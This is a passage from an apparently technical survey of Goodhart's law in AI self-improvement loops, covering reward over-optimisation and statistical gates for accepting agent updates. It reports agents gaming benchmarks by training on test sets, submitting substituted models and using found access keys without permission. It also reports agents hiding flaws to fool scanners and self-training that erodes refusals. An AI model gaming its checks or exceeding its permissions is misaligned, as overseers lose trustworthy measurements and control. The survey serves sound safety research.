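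With noise like this, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice among those tested, but the designers will expect too much of it. Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

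A simplified example has one kind of rare error instead of a full long tail. Suppose the evaluator has a bug that adds 30 points to one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality, and everything else is as in the first example. The loop tests a batch of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The averages work out as follows:

| Candidates tested | Winner's score | Winner's true solve rate |
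|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.8% | 63.2% |
| 100 | 72.5% | 64.8% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.9% |

The winner from 1,000 candidates scores far higher than the winner from ten but is a slightly worse agent, because the search has usually found the bug.

### What the score leaves out

A score can be free of noise and still miss something the designers care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person cares about L attributes and an AI system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another.

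Suppose a coding agent has nine hours of work to divide between correctness (a), speed (b) and security (c), so a + b + c = 9. The true value of the result is √a + √b + √c, and the square roots mean that each extra hour on a quality is worth less than the one before. The loop measures only √a + √b. If the agent starts with three hours on each and the loop gradually shifts the time away from security, this happens:

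| Hours on security | Measured part | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | 4.54 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The measured part rises in every row while the true value falls. The first hour taken from security lowers the true value very little. The last tenth of an hour raises the score by only 0.02 but lowers the true value by 0.29, so most of the loss comes late, when the score has almost stopped improving.

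If the agent had started with seven hours on security and one on each of the others, the true value would have risen from 4.65 to 5.20 before falling to 4.24. A team that checked the results early would have had good reason to trust the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is general. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise it would be using resources, and moving some of those resources to a measured attribute would raise the score. The loss need not be disastrous. In the example, it is limited to 0.95 because security can't be worth less than zero.

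A second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited loss: an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and states of the world that lie too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to meet the second condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two the objective includes, optimising them eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

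The theorem applies more closely to a self-improvement loop once the loop can no longer improve one quality without making another worse. Early on, a single change may improve several qualities at once, as often happened in the *Harmony Harness* experiments.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to require the system to keep every attribute the score leaves out constant, so that any gain in the score is a true gain. Limits on regressions, like those in the gates described earlier, partly achieve this, but only for attributes that someone has thought to measure. The second is for people to update the objective regularly so that it refers to whatever matters most at that point. They show that this works if the system changes the world slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible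 state, at least in their model.

### Over-optimised reward models

The classic measurements of over-optimising a proxy date from 2022 and concern reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and then provide the score for training a language model. Collecting human judgements at every step would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. Then they optimised language models to score well on these imitations and tracked how the original reward model's score changed.

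They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, the original reward model's score went up and later came down, even as the imitation's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found formulas for the original's score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

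Here d measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the model's answers are worse than they were before optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

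Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell less as optimisation continued. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final score in reinforcement learning by βd log k.

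Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because with noise alone the true score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the measured one. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form. They expected no adversarial effects because their language models, from the GPT-3 series, weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model. They warned that the formulas might fail for models that were. Today's coding agents do sometimes defeat their evaluators, so these curves aren't a sound basis for deciding how long a current loop can safely run.

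Much of the later work is theoretical. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that a trained model wouldn't exactly satisfy even a perfect objective, because its capacity and data are limited and training stops before reaching the optimum. They add that nobody can predict the point of failure, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimisation.

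The first claim is hard to dispute. The step from there to serious harm is weaker, because by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result it depends on the kind of errors the gap produces. Maier and colleagues argue only that the harmful kind is a plausible default. Gao and colleagues could predict where the peak would fall, but they had the original reward model to compare against, and the designers of a real loop have nothing equivalent for their true objective.

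### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much an objective must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy never changes and scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

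Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. The first is a plan made in complete ignorance, which has true value V₀. It is useless but harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over. The second is competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal, whose true value averages V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. This is much worse, because the agent may rearrange the world into something people can't live with. A result is catastrophic, by their definition, if its expected true value is below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, so an agent that causes a catastrophe is worse than one that does nothing useful.

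Their main theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where I is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables with these probabilities, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments, is p. It matters because the proxy has to rank many safe outcomes highly. The agent will find that most of them are out of reach in its actual environment, and it must still find a safe one next on the list.

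The theorem needs two strong assumptions besides a fixed proxy and a fully capable agent. The first is that what the agent can achieve is independent of what people want. The second is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models, however, generalise between similar cases. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

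The size of the bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and if p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. If each human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, that requires at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger requirement. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of the software's use, which might take terabytes to write down, and the list of safe outcomes might need millions or billions of entries. But if many outcomes are safe, identifying one takes much less information than writing it out. The theorem therefore gives a clear reason for concern about fixed objectives, but it doesn't establish that the requirement is out of reach.

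Their result on limited capability is more encouraging. They call it Goldilocks' law, and it concerns an agent that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the harmless baseline).

The number λ represents optimisation pressure. However few bits of information the designers can supply, some proxy within that budget and some positive λ produce a higher true value than V₀, provided only that the best ignorant plans have some chance of differing in true value. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not how to find them or tell whether a team's existing proxy is suitable.

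In a self-improvement loop, the right amount of optimisation pressure may also change from round to round. If the evaluator stays the same while the agent becomes more capable, a proxy that was good enough in round 5 may be too crude by round 50.

### Self-training that narrows a model

Some experiments have looked for these effects in self-improving systems. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the models' own answers for up to five rounds. In each round, the model answered every training problem 50 times. The next version learned from the correct answers, from pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or from the two in alternation. The tasks covered common sense, two levels of mathematics, and programming.

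Accuracy generally rose before levelling off after four or five rounds. In the best result for Mistral-7B, one of the models, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 61.8% to 72.8%. Wu and colleagues then examined Mistral-7B more closely and found three reasons to doubt that it had simply improved.

The first concerns problems that the initial version failed and later versions solved. The initial version solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught the model to choose answers it could already produce. This still helps anyone who asks a question only once. The test is weak for the common-sense questions, which are multiple choice, because 64 guesses would almost always include the right option.

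Second, the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, the equations they used. This could especially hurt later rounds, because a loop that trains on its own answers would have fewer different solutions to learn from.

The third is generalisation. After training on grade-school problems, the model attempted harder algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Two of the three methods made it worse at these. The other method, which used pairs of correct and incorrect answers throughout, raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Even the average score on the new test was misleading, because the gain came from the easier problems.

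These closer tests cover only one small, fairly old model, but variety declined with all three training methods and on all four tasks, so the decline is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

### Loss of safety during self-improvement

A self-improvement loop that rewards finished tasks can easily leave out any measure of whether the agent still refuses harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, and tests for it in agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

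To study self-improvement that changes a model's weights, the researchers tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks. Safety scores fell in every model after self-training. When the researchers repeated one such process and tested safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, they saw a gradual decline. An agent that controls a computer also began carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

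The memory experiment is more striking because the model's weights didn't change at all. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the stored strategies:

| | Without stored strategies | With stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
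| Carried out the request successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases with stored strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. This comparison can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of giving the model any long text about coding. Either way, a gate based only on solved tasks would have provided no reason to reject the change.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past cases in which certain actions had earned good feedback. In a typical case, a customer-service agent learns that refunds please people and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. Several top models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the 40 test cases by hand to include this temptation, so the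 figure measures how easily the models can be misled, not how often it would happen in normal use.

Agents that built and reused their own tools produced tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When they took tools from outside, they failed to spot and reject malicious ones almost 93% of the time.

### Score gaming in automated post-training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a task close to one round of a self-improvement loop. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small base model to score as high as possible on a target benchmark. The agents could search the web and choose their own data and methods, but they were not allowed to train on the test data, alter the evaluation or hand in a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations.

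The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. On narrow targets, the agents sometimes did better than the developers. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly. Google's version scored 67%, but Google had trained it to do many things.

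Some agents broke the rules by training on the test set, submitting a model that someone else had already trained, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues had a language model check every run for forbidden data and substituted models, and gave any flagged run only the base model's score. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark on this kind of behaviour, observes that several of the rules given to the agents are so specific that they may have been added after agents cheated in preliminary experiments.

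Using the access keys differs from the other two violations because the score could still be accurate. Training on the test set makes the score wrong, but data from an unauthorised source might produce a model that really is better. The agent's conduct would still be unacceptable, and a more accurate benchmark would not detect it.

Even in runs without cheating, an average score shows little about what improved. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues found that showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%, an increase about two-thirds as large as the best agent's. On graduate-level science questions, that agent raised the models' score from 8.5% to 25.5%, which is about the 25% expected from random guessing. Under the benchmark's weights, this rise accounts for about a quarter of the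 agent's total improvement.

### Whether more measures help

An obvious response is to add more measures, which reduces the effect of noise if they assess the same quality and their errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove a flaw that all the measures share. When quality and noise have equal variance and candidates are selected on one measure, on average half of the selected candidate's measured lead is real. With the average of four independent measures, the share rises to 80%.

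Adding measures can also cover attributes that the score omitted, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies if anything that matters is missing. Manheim and Garrabrant note that several metrics lead to similar dynamics, since each is itself a proxy. The benefit of adding a measure therefore depends on how that measure fails.

Suppose the loop in the nine-hour example adds a security scanner's reading to its score. The scanner could be imperfect in either of two ways.

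The first scanner detects only some kinds of flaw. Let s be the time spent on flaws it can detect and u the time spent on the others, and let security be worth (√(2s) + √(2u))/2, which equals √c when the total time c is split evenly. The scanner reports √s. The loop then spends three hours on detectable flaws and none on the others.

The second scanner can detect every flaw, but the agent can fool it, and an hour of hiding flaws raises the reading as much as two hours of fixing them. The loop ends up spending four and a half hours on hiding flaws and none on security.

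| Security measure in the score | True value after optimisation |
|---|---|
| Perfect measure | 5.20 |
| Scanner that misses some kinds of flaw | 4.69 |
| None | 4.24 |
| Scanner that is easier to fool than to satisfy | 3.00 |

The incomplete scanner recovers almost half of the loss. The scanner that the agent can fool is worse than having no security measure, because the agent spends time hiding flaws instead of improving correctness and speed. Before adding a measure to a score, designers need to ask whether the agent can raise it honestly more easily than it can fake it. The answer may change as the agent becomes more capable.

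A measure can also be useful without being part of the score. Wu and colleagues discovered the loss of variety, and Shao and colleagues the loss of refusals, with tests that played no part in training or selection. Those tests were informative partly because nothing had been optimising for them. If a loop starts selecting for variety or refusals, it will probably get more of what it selects for, but a rise in either score will then be weaker evidence of real improvement.

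## Deciding whether a measured gain is real

A candidate can pass a gate by luck even when the gate measures exactly the right thing. The greedy gate accepts any candidate that outscores the incumbent, so it doesn't account for luck.

### How often a greedy gate is wrong

Suppose the incumbent's true solve rate is 60% and a candidate's is 57%. If each attempts 100 tasks and their results are independent, the candidate scores higher about 31% of the time. Two versions of the same agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes this error less likely. But even if their results differ on only 20 tasks in every 100, the worse agent scores higher about 22% of the time. That error rate is still high for a decision that a loop may make hundreds of times.

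*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes an agent that solved programming problems and had instructions to stop at the first program it could parse. In round 17, the proposer suggested stopping once the program would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. But on 300 held-out problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

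One of those problems asks for the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of n days, with five workdays followed by two days off. The first example has n = 14, exactly two weeks, so the new version's program passed it despite ignoring part-weeks when calculating the maximum. The program failed the next example. The validation result was not strong evidence, because even if a change makes no difference, six altered results will split at least four to two in its favour about a third of the time.

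### The bias from reusing tasks

A loop that tests every candidate on the same tasks has a second problem, which is that the proposer learns from the results even if the tasks are secret. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, imagines a hidden test consisting of one task picked at random from a list, and a series of candidates that each solve only one task on the list, a different one each time. With 20 tasks on the list, the first candidate has a 5% chance of passing. Each rejection rules out one task, so if the first 19 candidates fail, the twentieth is certain to pass, although it is no better than the first.

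Gao and colleagues tested a greedy loop that used the same 20 questions to guide its proposals and to judge them. The average score on those questions rose by 24.4 percentage points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by round 10 the agent scored 2.2 points lower than at the start.

In one accepted update, the agent stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. It then got that question right whenever it came up again. But it also retrieved the memory for other questions that contained the word "album", which limited how many source paragraphs it could see. For a question about a Korean band's debut album, it lost the paragraph that said who had formed the band. Scores fell on 13 of the other questions and rose on none.

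### Betting on a candidate

A stricter gate asks for evidence that luck would rarely produce. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, does this with an imaginary bet. The gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. If the candidate is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining task. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the candidate each time, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. More generally,

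E ← E · (1 + λ) after a win, E ← E · (1 − λ) after a loss, accept if E ≥ 1/α,

where E is the stake, λ is the fraction it bets and α is the error rate the designers will allow, here 5%.

When the game is fair, the average stake stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This holds however often the gate checks the stake, so it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Eight wins in a row are enough for PACE to accept a change. The four wins and two losses in the Martian example would have left a stake of about 1.27.

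ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models (up to 3 billion parameters) that revised their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. PACE accepted that change and nothing else. The greedy gate accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% didn't help. In another experiment, no real gain was available and the models' answers varied at random. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. Each of these averages comes from only three to five runs. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in the main comparisons.

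PACE's caution can make it miss real gains. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points, while the greedy gate gained all 18. PACE's fixed bet contributes to this. It bets half its stake each time, so the stake shrinks in the long run unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks where its result differs from the current version's. A candidate that wins 12 and loses 8 in every 100 tasks is a real four-point improvement, but PACE would miss it more than half the time no matter how many tasks it ran. A smaller bet would find such gains but take longer to confirm large ones.

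### Limiting errors over a whole run

PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate separately. Over 30 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, it could accept 1.5 on average, and the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 79% if the tests are independent. Its guarantee also assumes that the test is fair to each new candidate, and reusing tasks can undermine that assumption. ZayxShawn treats whether the test stays fair as a question for experiments.

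Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a run ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and divide a total error allowance δ among all the tests. One way to do this gives the k-th test

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These amounts add up to at most δ however long the run lasts. With δ = 5%, a betting test would need a stake of 40 for the first candidate, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. There is then at least a 95% chance that the incumbent's true score never falls during the run. This guarantee requires a fixed objective, evidence that remains valid after the proposer has adapted to earlier results, and an evaluator that candidates can't modify. Rejected candidates also use up part of δ, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

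In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested each proposed successor against its parent on 25,000 random draws from a set of images. The first successor led by 11.9 points, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher than its parent during development, but that lead disappeared in this test, so the gate rejected it. On a final set of images, it was only 0.04 points better than its parent.

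It is less clear that the guarantee for the whole run is worthwhile. In simulations that mixed good, useless and harmful changes, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with this guarantee had at least one mistake, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the gate used a 5% limit for each candidate. But the stricter gate ended with lower scores and used more evaluations in all four settings. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented involved accepting changes with no effect, which would have done no direct harm.

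Later tests in a run also become very hard to pass. For one kind of small improvement, the chance of acceptance with up to 512 observations fell from 28.7% under a 5% limit to 4.6% under the limit for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would have reached only 14.6%. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test is also capped, the expected number of accepted updates is finite even in an endless run. Such a loop eventually stops improving unless it can gather stronger evidence.

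### How TRUST works

Gao and colleagues designed their own gate, TRUST, to keep more of the good updates. It limits the share of accepted updates that are seriously harmful, so a long run with many good updates can include an occasional bad one.

The designers first choose a tolerated loss ε, which was 10 percentage points in the main experiments. A candidate is unacceptable if its true score is at least that far below the incumbent's. This approach is called non-inferiority testing and is common in clinical trials, where researchers may want to show that a cheaper treatment isn't worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. The designers also choose a limit q, here 30%, on the false evolution rate:

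FER = E[ F / max(R, 1) ],

where R is the number of updates the gate accepts during the run, F is how many of those are unacceptable, and E denotes the average over possible runs. The limit q serves as an error budget, and each round works as follows:

1. The proposer offers a candidate. A language model reads the proposal and the history of earlier rounds, and its assessment determines how much of the remaining budget to spend on this test.
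2. The amount c sets the test's error limit, α = c(R + 1), where R now counts the updates accepted so far. If 30 rounds share the budget equally, c is 0.01. The stake then has to reach 100 while no updates have passed, but only 20 after four have.
3. The gate draws up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200 and runs both agents on each. It turns the difference between their scores, D, into Y = (1 + D)/2, which is 1 for a clear win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a clear loss.
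4. It updates the stake M after each task and accepts the candidate as soon as M reaches 1/α. If that doesn't happen within 40 tasks, the incumbent stays.

The rule for updating the stake is

M ← M · [1 + η(Y − u)/u], with u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ.

Here η is the fraction of its stake that the gate bets. The last term, ζβ, corrects for reuse. ζ is the chance that the next task is one the loop has used before, and β is an allowance for how much reuse might inflate a candidate's results. With a tolerated loss of 10 points and a new task, u is 0.45. If the gate bets half its stake, a win multiplies the stake by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. Ties count slightly in the candidate's favour because an unacceptable candidate would lose more often than it won. TRUST runs four bets of different sizes and averages their stakes.

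The proof that the false evolution rate stays within q starts with a single unacceptable candidate, which passes with probability at most α. If it passes, it makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the accepted updates, so on average it adds at most α/(R + 1), which is c, to the harmful share. The values of c for all candidates add up to at most q, so the average harmful share cannot exceed q either. The guarantee holds even if the language model judges candidates badly, although the loop may then miss some improvements.

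The proof relies on β being large enough. Gao and colleagues set it to 0.01, which corresponds to a two-point difference in percentage score, so they assume that a candidate at least 10 points worse than the incumbent will still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused tasks. After ten rounds the loop has used about 89% of its pool, so most of its evidence depends on this assumption. They give no way to estimate β from data. In their experiment with 20 reused questions, the gap between the validation gain and the held-out gain reached about 27 points. That loop reused its questions far more heavily than TRUST does, but the result shows that two points isn't automatically a safe allowance.

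### How TRUST performed

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three types of task, which were questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, reading comprehension with calculations, and programming. They tested each type with two language models and did five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings. Every run started from an agent with deliberate faults. On the Wikipedia questions, for example, it was instructed to answer with the first title it saw. The table shows averages across the six settings, and all the figures come from 300 held-out tasks. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier score during a run.

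| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that didn't help | Improving candidates accepted | Maximum drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.047 |

TRUST clearly prevented most of the bad updates that the greedy gate accepted. The evidence that it produces better final agents is weaker, since its average lead over the greedy gate is 1.2 points and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six settings. PACE and TRUST, the two statistical gates with good results, accepted only a small fraction of the improving candidates. A few large repairs seem to have been enough to produce those results, which is plausible for an agent that starts with planted faults. A loop with only small gains left might do worse with such selective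 gates.

The Statistical Gödel Machine did poorly partly because 40 tasks are far too few for it. The version in the table uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average can differ from the true one by chance. With these settings, a candidate needs a measured lead of about 32 points to pass in the first round and about 52 in the thirtieth. Another version, with a different bound, never accepted a candidate.

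The measured 2.78% also differs from the quantity the theorem limits. It is the share of accepted updates that failed to improve the held-out score. The theorem allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more, and it doesn't limit the share with smaller losses. The practical results are much better than the theorem guarantees, for reasons it doesn't explain.

They also depend on the settings. On the Wikipedia questions with one of the models, TRUST accepted nothing when the tolerated loss was zero. When it was 15 points, 58% of the accepted updates didn't help and the maximum drawdown was 5.3 points, much like the greedy gate. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the final gain from 11.6 points to 2.8. The standard value of each setting was at or close to the best, so a team that has to guess the values for a new task should expect weaker results.

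### Testing several measures

Tolerated losses can add up over many updates, as in the earlier example of repeated 5% increases in error. Drug-trial researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with two measures: sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Each new version lost half the tolerated amount on one measure and gained a quarter of it on the other. If the two measures alternate between losing and gaining, each falls by a quarter of the tolerated amount every two updates. A policy that compared each version only with the latest approved one consistently let the software deteriorate. Requiring each version to be acceptable against every earlier approved version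 controlled the deterioration.

A gate that checks more measures also rejects more harmless updates. Suppose a candidate is no worse than the incumbent on any of ten measures, and each measure has a check that such a candidate passes 95% of the time. If the checks are independent, the candidate passes all ten only about 60% of the time. If they aren't, the figure can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often the checks fail together.

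Requiring a candidate to pass every check doesn't increase the risk of accepting a bad one. A candidate with unacceptable security still has to pass the security check, so if that check wrongly passes such candidates at most 5% of the time, the whole decision does too. But requiring every check to pass means missing more improvements, or testing more to avoid missing them. For ten independent checks to all pass a harmless candidate 95% of the time, each must pass it about 99.5% of the time. If the tolerated loss is 5 percentage points and the two agents' results differ on 20% of tasks, this takes about 1,420 tasks per measure, instead of the 870 needed for each check to pass it 95% of the time.

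The opposite rule, which accepts a candidate if any measure shows a significant gain, does need a correction. With ten independent tests at a 5% error limit, a candidate that improves nothing has a 40% chance of appearing to improve something. Dividing the limit by ten reduces that chance to about 5%. A gate that requires a gain on at least one measure and no serious loss on the others can therefore keep the full 5% limit for each check against losses and must divide it only among the tests for gains.

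### What a statistically sound gain can mean

Passing a sound test shows that a candidate does better on tasks like those in the test, under the same conditions. Lu separates this from whether it will do better in use. His rule for accepting a successor requires

average measured gain > τ + b + √(2 log(1/δ) / m),

where τ is the improvement the designers want, b is an allowance for mismatch between the test and real use, δ is the error limit and m is the number of new paired tests. More tests shrink only the last term, so they can't make up for a faulty evaluator. The allowance b has to come from some other source of evidence.

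Lu also distinguishes finding solutions more often from increasing the number of solutions that can be accepted. He built a program that repairs small logic circuits by choosing AND, OR or XOR at each of seven points. A checker compares each proposed circuit with the required behaviour. The program needed 1,094 attempts on average when the checker only accepted or rejected proposals, and 10.4 when it also supplied an input on which the proposed circuit was wrong.

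That improves search about a hundredfold, measured by calls to the checker, but the program could solve the same 2,187 problems in both cases. If it were allowed to change only four of the seven points, it could solve only 81, however well it searched. A benchmark that limits attempts might show a large gain from either better feedback or wider permissions, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone which had changed.

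### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Statistical gates make mistakes because their evidence is limited. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a gate with access to a candidate's complete code can't always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and nothing else.

To see why none exists, suppose that the incumbent outputs 0 and that outputting 1 would be better. Suppose also that a candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate's answer is "accept" and 1 if it is "reject". The gate is wrong either way, because it either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided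 that one achievable score is better than another.

Judging every proposal correctly is impossible in general, and Moser and colleagues show that the seemingly easier task of finding one improvement among many proposals is too. This holds even for a search procedure that can read the proposer's code, because the proposer can build its candidates around the procedure's answer.

A gate that tosses coins can't keep its chance of error to a third or less on every candidate either. If it could, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the chance of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least half. That program would never be wrong, but no such program exists. Hiding the gate's code may stop a proposer from building the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists, so the gate can't be right in every case.

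A gate can avoid every bad update by rejecting everything, or catch every good one by accepting everything, but the requirement is to do both. The Gödel machine accepts only improvements it can prove, so it misses infinitely many others. PACE, TRUST and the Statistical Gödel Machine don't contradict the theorem, because they limit bad acceptances without guaranteeing that they catch every improvement.

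The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible programs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a gate will fail in an ordinary loop. It doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates, and it doesn't cover gates that consult a person. Its closest practical counterpart is a proposer that has learned to predict its evaluator, which is a good reason to keep the proposer and evaluator separate.

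Ordinary loops also stop each test after a fixed time and consider a limited number of candidates. Moser and colleagues prove that, under these limits, a gate can run every candidate and reliably find an improvement in the time-limited score if there is one. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate to compute the gate's decision, and that takes longer than its time limit.

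The remaining danger is that the time-limited score can rise while true quality falls. Suppose an agent solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any of them before the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
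| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's decisions are correct for the measured score every time. The scores contain no noise for a statistical test to remove, and the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. These updates are improvements if users need answers within the limit, but if users would have been happy to wait, the updates have removed half of what the agent could do. Moser and colleagues constructed this sequence to show that such a decline is possible, and they don't estimate how likely a real proposer is to find such a sequence. They suggest keeping the short limit for routine rounds and occasionally retesting with a longer one, which would reveal the loss once the slow solutions had time to finish.

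## Experiments comparing single-score and multi-objective selection

A fair comparison of selection rules would change only the rule and give both loops the same starting agent, proposer, budget and tests. Few published comparisons do this. Systems that keep several measures separate usually also have other new features, and those often account for more of the improvement than the selection rule does.

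### Changing only the acceptance rule

Yu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair comparison. Their system, Harmony Harness, evolves coding agents for functionality and security, using the Tchebycheff rule with several sets of weights. In one experiment, they replaced that rule with others. The agents worked on SecRepoBench, where each task is to fill in missing code in a real C or C++ project. Unit tests check whether the code works, and an attack on a known vulnerability checks whether it is secure. Every version started from the same harness and had the same token budget. The table shows percentages of the 30 tasks that the loop learned from, called the evolve tasks.

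| Selection rule | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Two harnesses evolved separately, then combined | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
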